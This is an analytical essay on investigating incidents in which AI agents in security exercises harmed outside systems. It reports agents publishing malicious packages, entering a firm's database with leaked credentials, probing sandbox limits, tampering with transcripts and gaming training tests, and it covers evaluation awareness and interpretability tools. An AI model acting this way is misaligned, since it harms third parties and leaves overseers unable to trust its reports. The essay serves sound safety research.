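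Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of AISI's runs but took a severely harmful action in a third of Anthropic's. The two evaluations counted different things, and Anthropic used an automated tester to search for failures, so neither rate can be used to estimate how often the model would harm someone in ordinary use.

In a second scenario, models doing ordinary software and data work could complete their task only by probing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, had the highest rate at 70%. Other models besides Mythos 5 are therefore also ready to cross boundaries, and this readiness extends beyond security exercises, where breaking into things is the point.

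A third scenario used a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried it out. Researchers had also deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. That variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Since it was pursuing a score, this result also suggests that training can make a model more likely to use harm as a means without making harm its goal.

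### Simulation awareness and tests of alignment

Replays are particularly limited for studying these incidents because an agent in a replay is right to say that its surroundings are simulated, while the agents in the real intrusions were wrong to say so. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the agent made this kind of statement in every severely harmful run. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but treated the people in it as bots or actors.

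High rates of attack in a simulation may overstate the danger elsewhere, because the models may have recognised the simulation and played along. The tester's human characters sometimes sounded like a language model because a language model had written them. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case, since it wrote in 89% of AISI's scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the edited summaries.

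Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. They argue that evaluators should take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model calls its surroundings simulated. That seems right for an agent with tools. If it attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated, and it is often wrong about that, a tester who discards those runs will miss the cause of the accidental harm.

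A model may also behave better if it suspects that researchers are testing its alignment, meaning whether it respects the limits people set for it, and this can bias the results in the opposite direction. This suspicion is separate from simulation awareness, because an agent could think that a network is fake and still believe that its testers want to see whether it will attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose correctly in 45% of its answers. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less.

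XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to this improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised the evaluation. AISI found signs of the same problem when it replayed its own incident. Opus 5.5, the only model that never continued the attack, showed more suspicion in its written reasoning that it was in an alignment test.

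In its one experiment that bears directly on training, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained a copy with a wider range of exercises on respecting limits. An automated grader scored the copy and the released model for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best conduct) to 10 (worst). The median score was 2 for the copy and 4 for the released model. Because both came from the same starting point, the exercises probably account for much of the difference. They might also have taught the copy to recognise situations in which researchers test for restraint, and the published scores do not separate the two effects.

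Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to do severe harm even when they had concluded that their environment was fake, but this doesn't settle the matter either. A model with better habits would hold back in a fake environment, and so would a model that suspected its testers were watching for harm there. Comparing only the runs in which a model never mentions a test would exclude some runs affected by this suspicion, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

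## Questioning the model and reading its internal activations

An investigator who suspects that an agent noticed something without writing it down can question the model after the run has ended, because the developer still has the model and the transcript. The investigator cuts the transcript at a chosen point, as in a replay, but then adds a question as a human message, samples many responses, and counts how often the model gives each answer.

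Anthropic used such questions mainly to find out whether its models thought their targets were real and whether they thought they were doing real harm. It trusts the answers and the chain of thought more than its other evidence because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing why it acted and saying so honestly. The company therefore also examined the models' internal activity, which doesn't depend on the model's account but is harder to interpret.

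### How Mythos 5's answers changed

Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this changed greatly during the run:

| Part of the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around action 70 | Peak of about 88% |
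| Up to about action 170 | Around 60% |
| From about action 250 to the first compaction, around action 870 | Mostly 5% to 25% |
| Between the compactions, including publication | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction, around action 1,690 | About 40%, then about 30% |

Anthropic thinks the early peak suggests that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful. The peak fits the misgivings the model wrote down unprompted at action 82, but at that point it had only committed to a plan. By the time it published, it almost always denied any real-world impact, even when asked directly. The evidence that it was aware of the risk is therefore much stronger for the decision than for the upload.

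The early fall is harder to interpret because the question was about the model's actions, and its actions had changed. By action 250 it was trying one email provider after another. A model that answers "no" at that stage may believe that nothing around it is real, or only that signing up for an email account hurts nobody. The second explanation would not account for a "no" about the publication itself.

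After the second compaction, the model was much more likely to say that its actions could have real effects, even though a compaction summary contains no new evidence about the internet. Its answers evidently depended partly on how much of its earlier reasoning was in its context, and in what form.

When Mythos 5 did admit possible harm, it usually gave a small probability, such as 10%. When Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. At action 81, for example, it first gave a 5% chance that its target belonged to a real third party. When Anthropic challenged this figure, the model called it "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new.

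Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one doesn't honestly report what the model believes. That may be slightly too strong, since people sometimes honestly change their minds when asked to think again. But honest reconsideration should sometimes make the risk seem larger, and then the model should have stopped. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In the remaining 37%, it presumably carried on without retracting the admission, which is the closest of the three responses to legal recklessness.

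Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, in 27% of answers compared with 13%. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. Alternatively, the promise of privacy may hint to the model that it has something to confess. An investigator could check this by asking the same private question about a machine that really is part of the exercise. If the promise also doubled the admissions there, the promise itself would be causing them.

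Timing had a smaller effect. The model acknowledged harm in 13% of answers given right after a dangerous action and 17% of those given after other actions. Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive of rationalisation. It adds that more samples from the same points would hardly make the comparison more precise, because answers from the same point tend to be similar.

### What the question itself contributes

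Interrupting an agent to ask whether real people could get hurt gives it a reason to think they could, so a "yes" may reflect a belief the model formed only when it read the question. Wording also matters, as Anthropic found that a model often responds differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?"

Opus 4.7's answers about permission illustrate the problem. It usually claimed to be authorised but always backed down when Anthropic asked who had authorised it. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, reasoning that taking part in an exercise with a predefined target was permission enough. In its follow-up question, Anthropic also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to any authorisation.

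That question strongly hinted at the answer. A child who knows how to carry may notice a mistake in a sum only when a teacher asks, "Did you carry the one?" Opus 4.7 likewise understood what authorisation requires but hardly ever raised the matter unprompted, so it most likely formed the belief that it lacked permission when Anthropic asked. Its concession is therefore poor evidence that it knew this when it acted, though it is good evidence that it should have known.

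Anthropic put a more pointed question to the research model, telling it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asking whether that was biased. The model conceded this at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it also concluded that its surroundings were real. Those answers are more informative than an admission of bias alone, because a model that was merely agreeing with its questioner could have admitted bias without giving up the conclusion that it was in a simulation, on which its attack depended.

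Leading questions can still be useful for comparing models. When Anthropic asked about bias just after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of answers. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, continuing from the same transcript, admitted it in nearly all of theirs. The wording can't easily explain such a large difference. But the newer models had not done the reasoning themselves, and they may accept criticism more readily. Asking them the same question about a transcript with balanced reasoning would show whether they also admit bias that isn't there.

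Recording only the option a model rates most likely can also hide its uncertainty. The early version of Opus 4.6 identified the machines around it as built for the exercise in 79% of answers, and as a real third party's, used by arrangement with the organisers, in 21%. It never picked an unrelated outsider as the most likely owner. Opus 4.7 might never have picked one either, even though it gave an unrelated company a probability of 25% on average.

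Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what the model would do in a hypothetical case instead of what it believes. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would still take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it did. The answers support the view that the model did not want to harm outsiders, but they don't make it any clearer whether it believed these particular targets were real.

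The best way to check a model's answer is to compare it with what the model does when nobody is questioning it. The two can differ greatly, and in UK AISI's replays Mythos 5 kept attacking people it said the attack would harm. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify a model's answers or its chain of thought, since both come from the model under investigation.

### Two tools for reading activations

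Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They carry information that the model may use without writing it down, but a person can't read them directly.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Calling the rebuilt version *ĥ*, training reduces the average of

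‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the two. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser learns to include it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions are uninformative at first and improve as the reconstruction does.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructor did not recover between a fifth and two fifths of the variation from the text.

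Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary text. That start, together with a penalty during later training, keeps the descriptions readable. But the training does not reward a description for being true, and a false detail hardly lowers the verbaliser's reward if it barely affects the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs' descriptions do include false details. When a passage is about a historical dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

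The template lens is simpler. For a word such as "perhaps", it averages the activations that come just before that word in a large collection of text. This average is the template, and the tool scores how strongly a new activation resembles it. A high score means that the model is in a state like the one that usually precedes "perhaps", even if it then writes something else. Each score covers only a single word, so it can suggest that there was doubt but not what the doubt was about.

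### What the tools found

In the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic found 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the NLA described a real one. In another case, just as the model was about to connect to a database, the NLA described the database as real and accessible from the internet.

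The template lens supported the same conclusion. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations at 11.6% of token positions resembled those that precede words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model wrote none of these words in the sentences about simulation.

Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. It looked for descriptions suggesting that the model was rationalising, and counted a signal as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five descriptions generated for the same answer. It found a stable signal in 103 answers (4%). One description described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

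Anthropic points out a benign reading of this description. In these answers the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. The description may therefore only summarise the text, since writing such an argument involves building a justification whether or not the model believes it.

In the research model, the NLA detected a consistent signal of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was still looking for reasons to carry on. The tools detected no sign of hidden doubt elsewhere in its reasoning. Of the 210 responses to the hypothetical question in which the model continued, 10 had a stable signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in responses where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop.

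This comparison is weaker than it looks. If the check covered only the 15 responses to that question in which the model said no and didn't continue, it would have about a 50% chance of finding no signals even if they were as common there as in the other 210. A model that is stopping also has no reason to argue for continuing, so the benign reading predicts the same result.

Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own. NLAs can produce false details, single-word scores are hard to interpret, and the results of both tools depend on how researchers set them up. Anthropic still gives the findings some weight because they agree with the model's inconsistent answers. But that agreement is partly a result of which answers the researchers examined, since the rationalisation signals come from answers to the same kind of question.

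The 19% figure has a further weakness, because the word "real" might come from the verbaliser and not from the activation it describes. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model, and separate copies of Mythos 5 classified most of the same run's tool outputs as real when shown them without context. It might therefore call a well-known payment page real even if the activation records only that the agent is looking at that page. "Real" may also mean only that the page worked.

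### How to test a reading of a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model's beliefs can't be observed, so they can't compare an NLA's description with the truth. Instead, they change the input and check whether the description changes as it should. One test looked for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that NLAs found this suspicion on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. Benchmark problems also look different from conversations, so the descriptions might merely have reflected the kind of text. But rewriting the test material to be more realistic reduced the suspicion in the descriptions, which is better evidence that they reflected what the model suspected.

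A second type of test is to change the activation and see what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA indicated that it was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

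They also asked an AI auditor to find out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with access to an NLA did better than those without. The right answer was known in this test, but finding a trained-in fault is different from establishing what a model believed at one moment in a long run.

Neither the test on evaluations nor the rhyme concerns a belief that a network is real, so an investigator could start by running Mythos 5 through an exercise that really is simulated and counting how often the NLA outputs "real" when the model writes "simulated". The 19% from the incident would mean very little if the rate in the exercise were 15%, but if it were 1%, the activations would clearly differ between the two settings.

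The investigator could also use the reconstructor to check a description, by replacing "real" with "simulated" and seeing whether the rebuilt activation matches the original less well. If it matches equally well, the word gave the reconstructor no information, and the investigator should ignore it.

Outsiders can try such tests on open models, because the researchers released their code and several trained NLAs. Outsiders would need Anthropic's cooperation to try them on Mythos 5.

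### What it would take to show knowledge

Even if the tools passed these tests, an accurate reading would show only that the model had encoded the idea of a real network, not that it believed the network was real. A model that considers whether the internet is real has to represent that possibility even if it then rejects it.

The model may also have had no settled belief about whether the scenario was real. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted UK AISI as unsure "to what extent" the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, which treats belief as a matter of degree. In the institute's 100 simulated challenges, models often stated in one part of a transcript that the services they were using were real and in another that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues quote Mythos 5 declaring in capital letters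 that it was talking to the real GitHub and, on another occasion, just as emphatically, that it was not. In such cases, the investigator has to ask which view the model was acting on when it took the harmful step.

To conclude that a model knew an outsider was real, researchers should find a signal of this in its activations at that step and show that the signal affects what the model does. They could strengthen the signal before the upload and see whether the model stops, or weaken it and see whether the model drops precautions that make sense only if outsiders are real. If neither change made any difference, the agent could hardly be said to have used the information, even though its activations contained it. However, a model that knew and didn't care would also continue with the upload when the signal was strengthened, so the researchers would have to check that the change at least alters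 what the model says about its surroundings.

Wilful blindness would require the model to have thought it highly probable that it was dealing with an outsider. A slight rise in activations that resemble those before "perhaps" may reflect unspoken doubt, but it doesn't show that the model thought this. The phrase "probably simulated" also expresses doubt, and it may be sincere.

To show deliberate avoidance, the tools would have to link Mythos 5's failure to test its internet systematically with a suspicion about what a test would find. Researchers could offer the model an easy, reliable test when it committed to its plan, then strengthen the internal signal that the network is real. If the model declined the test more often as its suspicion grew, but still used similar tests for harmless technical questions, its behavior would look much more like deliberate avoidance, as with the courier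 who decides not to open the suitcase.

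## Combining the evidence into a finding

An investigator who has read the log, replayed the run and questioned the model will have many observations that seem to support different explanations. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, continued when it encountered signs of the real internet, and abandoned its upload route when a line of output explicitly identified the host as real. An investigator who already favours one explanation can find support for it in all three observations.

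The investigator can guard against this by dividing the incident into separate acts and harms and listing every possible explanation for each harm. They should go through the evidence only after making this list, asking how probable each item would be under each explanation.

### Comparing explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a procedure of this kind in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) and called it the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then checks each item of evidence against every hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis equally well has no diagnostic value. For example, a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but hardly helps a doctor decide which illness it is. The analyst tries to reject hypotheses rather than confirm them, and checks whether the conclusion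 depends on one or two items that might be wrong.

Mythos 5's long struggle to get a registry account doesn't help distinguish between targeted, instrumental and accidental harm. The agent needed the account to publish its package, whether it wanted to harm strangers, meant to use them or gave them no thought.

Tests of Heuer's method have had mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) that it made people less inclined to favour their first hypothesis, but only if they had no experience of intelligence work. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts newly trained in the method with untrained colleagues. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Adjusting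 each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, helped much more and cut the average error by 61%.

Several investigators could therefore fill in the matrix separately and average their figures. Even if the matrix doesn't make any one investigator more accurate, it lets a reader see which judgment to dispute.

### Likelihood ratios

Heuer's analysts usually mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis. A likelihood ratio also records how strongly the item counts. For evidence *E* and hypotheses *H₁* and *H₂*, it is

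P(*E* | *H₁*) / P(*E* | *H₂*),

the probability of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To update the odds between the hypotheses, the investigator multiplies them by this ratio:

P(*H₁* | *E*) / P(*H₂* | *E*) = [P(*H₁*) / P(*H₂*)] × [P(*E* | *H₁*) / P(*E* | *H₂*)].

Opus 4.7 deleted one account although it had a list of 433 users. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that carelessness and a wish to do damage are equally likely, and judges that a careless agent would stop at one deletion 80% of the time and a destructive one 10% of the time. These probabilities are invented. Stopping at one deletion is then 8 times as likely from a careless agent as from a destructive one, so the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of carelessness, a probability of about 89%.

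With more than two hypotheses, the investigator multiplies each one's starting probability by the probabilities in its column, then divides each product by the sum of the products for all the columns. This is valid only if the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that seeing one wouldn't change the probability of another.

### The package incident as a matrix

Mythos 5's package led to at least two harms that need separate findings. Fifteen outside systems ran malicious code, and the agent later entered a security firm's database. Each harm may have been an end, a means or a side effect, or the agent may have had no stable aim and merely continued what it was doing.

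**Every probability in the next two tables is invented.** Each is a guess at how likely the evidence would be if the column's hypothesis were true. All four hypotheses start at 25%, so the differences in the results come only from the evidence. The first table covers the 15 systems.

| Evidence | End | Means | Side effect | No stable aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did no work to get these particular systems to install the package | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
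| It later went back to working on its fictional target | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| In replays, it never uploaded by its original route once told plainly that the host was real | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.112 |
| **Resulting probability** | **0.2%** | **8%** | **70%** | **22%** |

The second covers the database.

| Evidence | End | Means | Side effect | No stable aim |
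|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used one firm's leaked credentials to enter that firm's database | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| It later went back to working on its fictional target | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| In replays, it never uploaded by its original route once told plainly that the host was real | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.036 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.096 |
| **Resulting probability** | **8%** | **68%** | **4%** | **20%** |

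The leading explanation changes from side effect to means, mainly because of the first row. Strangers' scanners installed the package without help from the agent, but the agent had to use the credentials itself to get into the database. An investigator who asked only whether "the incident" was instrumental would have to give the same answer for the installation and the use of the credentials.

In the third row, the figure for harm as an end is 0.05 for the 15 systems and 0.30 for the database. The database figure is higher because Anthropic's replays tested whether the agent would upload a package to a real registry, which is weaker evidence about whether it would enter a real database. If Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of entry and the agent held back just as reliably, the investigator could use 0.05 for the database too, and the probability that the harm was an end would fall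 from 8% to about 1%.

The result also depends on the initial probabilities. Few people would initially consider a wish to harm strangers as likely as the other explanations. If it started at 1% and the others shared the rest equally, its final probability for the database would be about 0.25%.

The two findings should also stay separate in the report. If errors in the two findings were independent, the chance that both leading explanations were right would be 0.70 × 0.68, or about 48%. A single account that combined them would then be slightly more likely wrong than right, even though each explanation was probably right.

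Both tables cover only the agent's aim. Assessing what the agent knew about the owners of these systems requires a separate matrix, with different hypotheses and partly different evidence.

### An agent with no stable aim

An agent predicts its next step from the text in its context, and in a security exercise the usual next step after getting a new password is to try it. Mythos 5 might have entered the database only for that reason. The momentum effect in Anthropic's replays, where a reminder about scope had much less effect within three turns, is a reason to take this explanation seriously.

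The long effort to publish counts against the hypothesis that the agent had no stable aim. Mythos 5 pursued the same result for more than 1,300 actions, changing methods when one failed. An agent that only continued its latest activity would probably have drifted into something else. But the first compaction came in the middle of this effort, and the summary may have preserved the plan. The agent's return to its fictional target is open to the same doubt, because it began the second package at about action 1,685, close to the second compaction. If a summary restating the task revived the old goal, an agent with no stable aim would be nearly as likely to return to the target as an agent with one. Raising the probability of a return without a stable aim from 0.40 to 0.80 in the tables increases the probability of this hypothesis to about 36% for the 15 systems and 34% for the database.

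An investigator could test whether the agent's aim depended on its notes by replaying the run several times from a summary that states the task and the known facts but omits the plan. If the agent settled on the same plan again, the aim would not depend on reading its earlier intentions. If it chose a different plan each time, its apparent persistence would depend heavily on its notes. A plan kept in notes can still guide behaviour, so this second result alone wouldn't show that the agent had no aim during the incident.

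The hypothesis suggests a different fix, though it doesn't excuse the agent or its developer. An agent that keeps going out of momentum needs frequent interruptions more than it needs better goals.

### Three readings of one model

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed that its surroundings were simulated. It wrote that they were, and it often said so when questioned. Anthropic's internal readings weakly suggested that these statements didn't fully reflect its internal state, but suppose for this example that a reading had supported them. If each of these three pieces of evidence is three times as likely from a sincere believer as from an insincere agent, multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Starting from even odds, sincerity would then be about 96% likely.

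This is a mistake, because the three are not independent. The investigator put the question to a model that had its own earlier reasoning in its context, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it has written. The internal reading comes from activations that the same text helped to produce. For the second item, the correct ratio is therefore

P(*E₂* | *E₁*, *H₁*) / P(*E₂* | *E₁*, *H₂*),

which takes the first item as already known. To continue with invented figures, suppose that a model that has called its surroundings simulated repeats this under questioning 95% of the time if it is sincere and 80% if it is not. The answer then has a ratio of only 1.19. If the internal reading agrees in 90% and 80% of cases, its ratio is 1.13. The total is about 4, not 27, and the probability of sincerity is 80%.

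Natural language autoencoders and the template lens overlap in a similar way because they read the same activations. Anthropic regards agreement between them as meaningful evidence that the model had encoded a concept. That is reasonable, since the tools work differently and are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But if an activation encodes the idea of a real website without any belief that the website is real, both tools may pick up the idea, and an investigator could misread both results in the same way.

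Asking the same question many times also adds less than it seems to. If an investigator takes *m* answers at each of several points in a transcript, and answers from the same point have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers in total are worth only about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 answers from each of ten points and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand answers are worth about 20. The investigator would learn more by adding points than by adding answers.

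Records from outside the model are more independent. The registry logs when it received the package, and the security firm's server logs which records someone opened. A biased chain of thought can't affect these logs, although they can't show what the agent believed. OpenAI's agents could alter parts of their own transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. In such a case, an investigator should check important actions against the victim's records before using them in a matrix.

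### Reading too much into a transcript, or too little

In the 1970s, researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been pointing out the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, studied the videos and concluded that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

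*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this episode with research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share. They argue that scheming researchers also readily attribute human traits to their subjects, rely on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. Summerfield was then at the UK AI Security Institute, which a year later had to explain why a model had invented identities to deceive a software maintainer.

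A single intrusion is anecdotal evidence, and a vivid line from a chain of thought can make it misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked their quoted excerpts for clarity from a few random examples that a classifier had flagged, and they report how often each kind of reasoning occurred. The replays also provide the comparisons that the ape researchers often lacked.

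Summerfield's criticism applies more strongly to the term "motivated reasoning", which suggests that a wish to finish the task biased the model's judgment. Habit is a simpler explanation. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. The websites in these episodes really were simulated. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in artificial settings may make its models lean towards thinking a setting is simulated whenever they are unsure. A model with this habit would make mistakes in one direction even if it had no drive to complete the task.

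Other training records suggest that habit isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic sorted the episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a constraint:

| Argument | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| The tests won't check this | 42.1% |
| An invented excuse to give up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key contains | 15.5% |
| A loophole in the rules | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
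| This isn't real | 0.5% |

Hardly any of these arguments depended on the situation being a simulation, so the model's tendency to reach convenient conclusions was much wider than its habit of arguing that way. Sometimes the convenient conclusion was to stop, which doesn't fit a simple drive to carry on. But these cases were mild, and Anthropic doesn't know how closely they relate to the severe one.

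The two explanations predict different behaviour in a task that the agent is allowed to do only on a live system. A model with the habit would still tend to call the system simulated, while a model that reasons towards whatever lets it finish would tend to call it real. Until someone runs such a test, an investigator can safely write that the agent's errors favoured continuing, but not that a desire to continue caused them.

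The opposite mistake is to excuse an agent because of its own explanation. Anthropic did this in July, and its automated monitor similarly accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real. A statement that makes the agent's next step seem acceptable has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an agent looking for permission would write it about as readily as one that believed it. A statement that makes the next step harder to justify is much stronger evidence. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, gained nothing by writing that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. An admission in reply to a leading question deserves no more weight than an excuse.

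### Who should judge

Developers can examine the exact version of the model, its activations and its training records, which outsiders usually can't. But they also have an interest in what the investigation finds. Anthropic concluded in September that the incidents were serious but didn't represent a new kind of misalignment, and that current training methods could probably address the faults it had found. Anthropic sells the model and would like both conclusions to be true, so someone else should check them. Its interest doesn't justify rejecting them, and by then it had overturned a July verdict that was more favorable to its model.

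Anthropic made part of this possible by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript. Anyone can now count how often the agent considered outsiders, or give the passages to graders from another company. They would still need Anthropic's help to rerun the model as it was, with its cyber safeguards off, or to inspect its activations.

AISI's investigation of its own incident is a partial check on Anthropic's assessment. Järviniemi and colleagues built their own scenarios and tested models from two developers, and they also found that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured continuing. But AISI had connected the agents to the internet, so it too has an interest in how much of the blame falls on the model. Its researchers also worked closely with Anthropic's, and the two teams discussed their findings before Anthropic published its assessment alongside AISI's. The agreement between the reports is therefore some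 evidence, but weaker than agreement between two teams that had never spoken.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, while two other outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

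METR appears not to have published anything comparable on Anthropic's four incidents by early December 2026. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on September 9, with an initial term of eight weeks and an option to extend. If the initial term began that day, it ended in early November. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

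METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic that readers could easily mistake for the missing one, but neither investigates an intrusion. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact it, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

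Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that the closer access arranged in October raised questions about independent oversight. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for its access has a reason not to criticise that company. A right to report what the company removed, as in the November review, reduces this conflict of interest while letting the evaluator keep its access. It would be better still if the developer could not choose which incidents outsiders investigate.

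### Wording the finding

Readers interpret words such as "probably" very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Since 2015, *Intelligence Community Directive 203* has given such terms numerical ranges, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. It also tells analysts not to put the probability of an event in the same sentence as their level of confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence, because readers tend to confuse the two.

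Anthropic's September assessment includes a chart that rates each model's conduct from green to red. One cell for Mythos 5 is orange, with a note that internal readings "weakly suggest" its statements didn't reflect its internal state. A reader can't tell from the color whether the rating reflects the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the conduct, or both.

A finding should name one harm, one moment and the main rival explanation. If the invented figures in the first table were real estimates, an investigator could write: "The exposure of the 15 systems was likely a side effect of publishing the package. The main alternative is that the agent had no stable aim. Our confidence is low, because one company ran all the replays and nobody has tested the alternative." METR came close to this format when it found that the Hugging Face attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how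 the scorer worked rather than by stealing answers. That wording shows readers how sure METR is and which explanation it thought less likely.

### How much proof each decision needs

A repair is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If it costs *c*, and saves *b* when a particular explanation is correct, the developer should make it when the probability of that explanation is above *c*/*b*. A repair that costs 1 and would save 20 if the explanation is correct is worth making at any probability above 5%. Demanding proof first would be a mistake, and Anthropic has made a similar one. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

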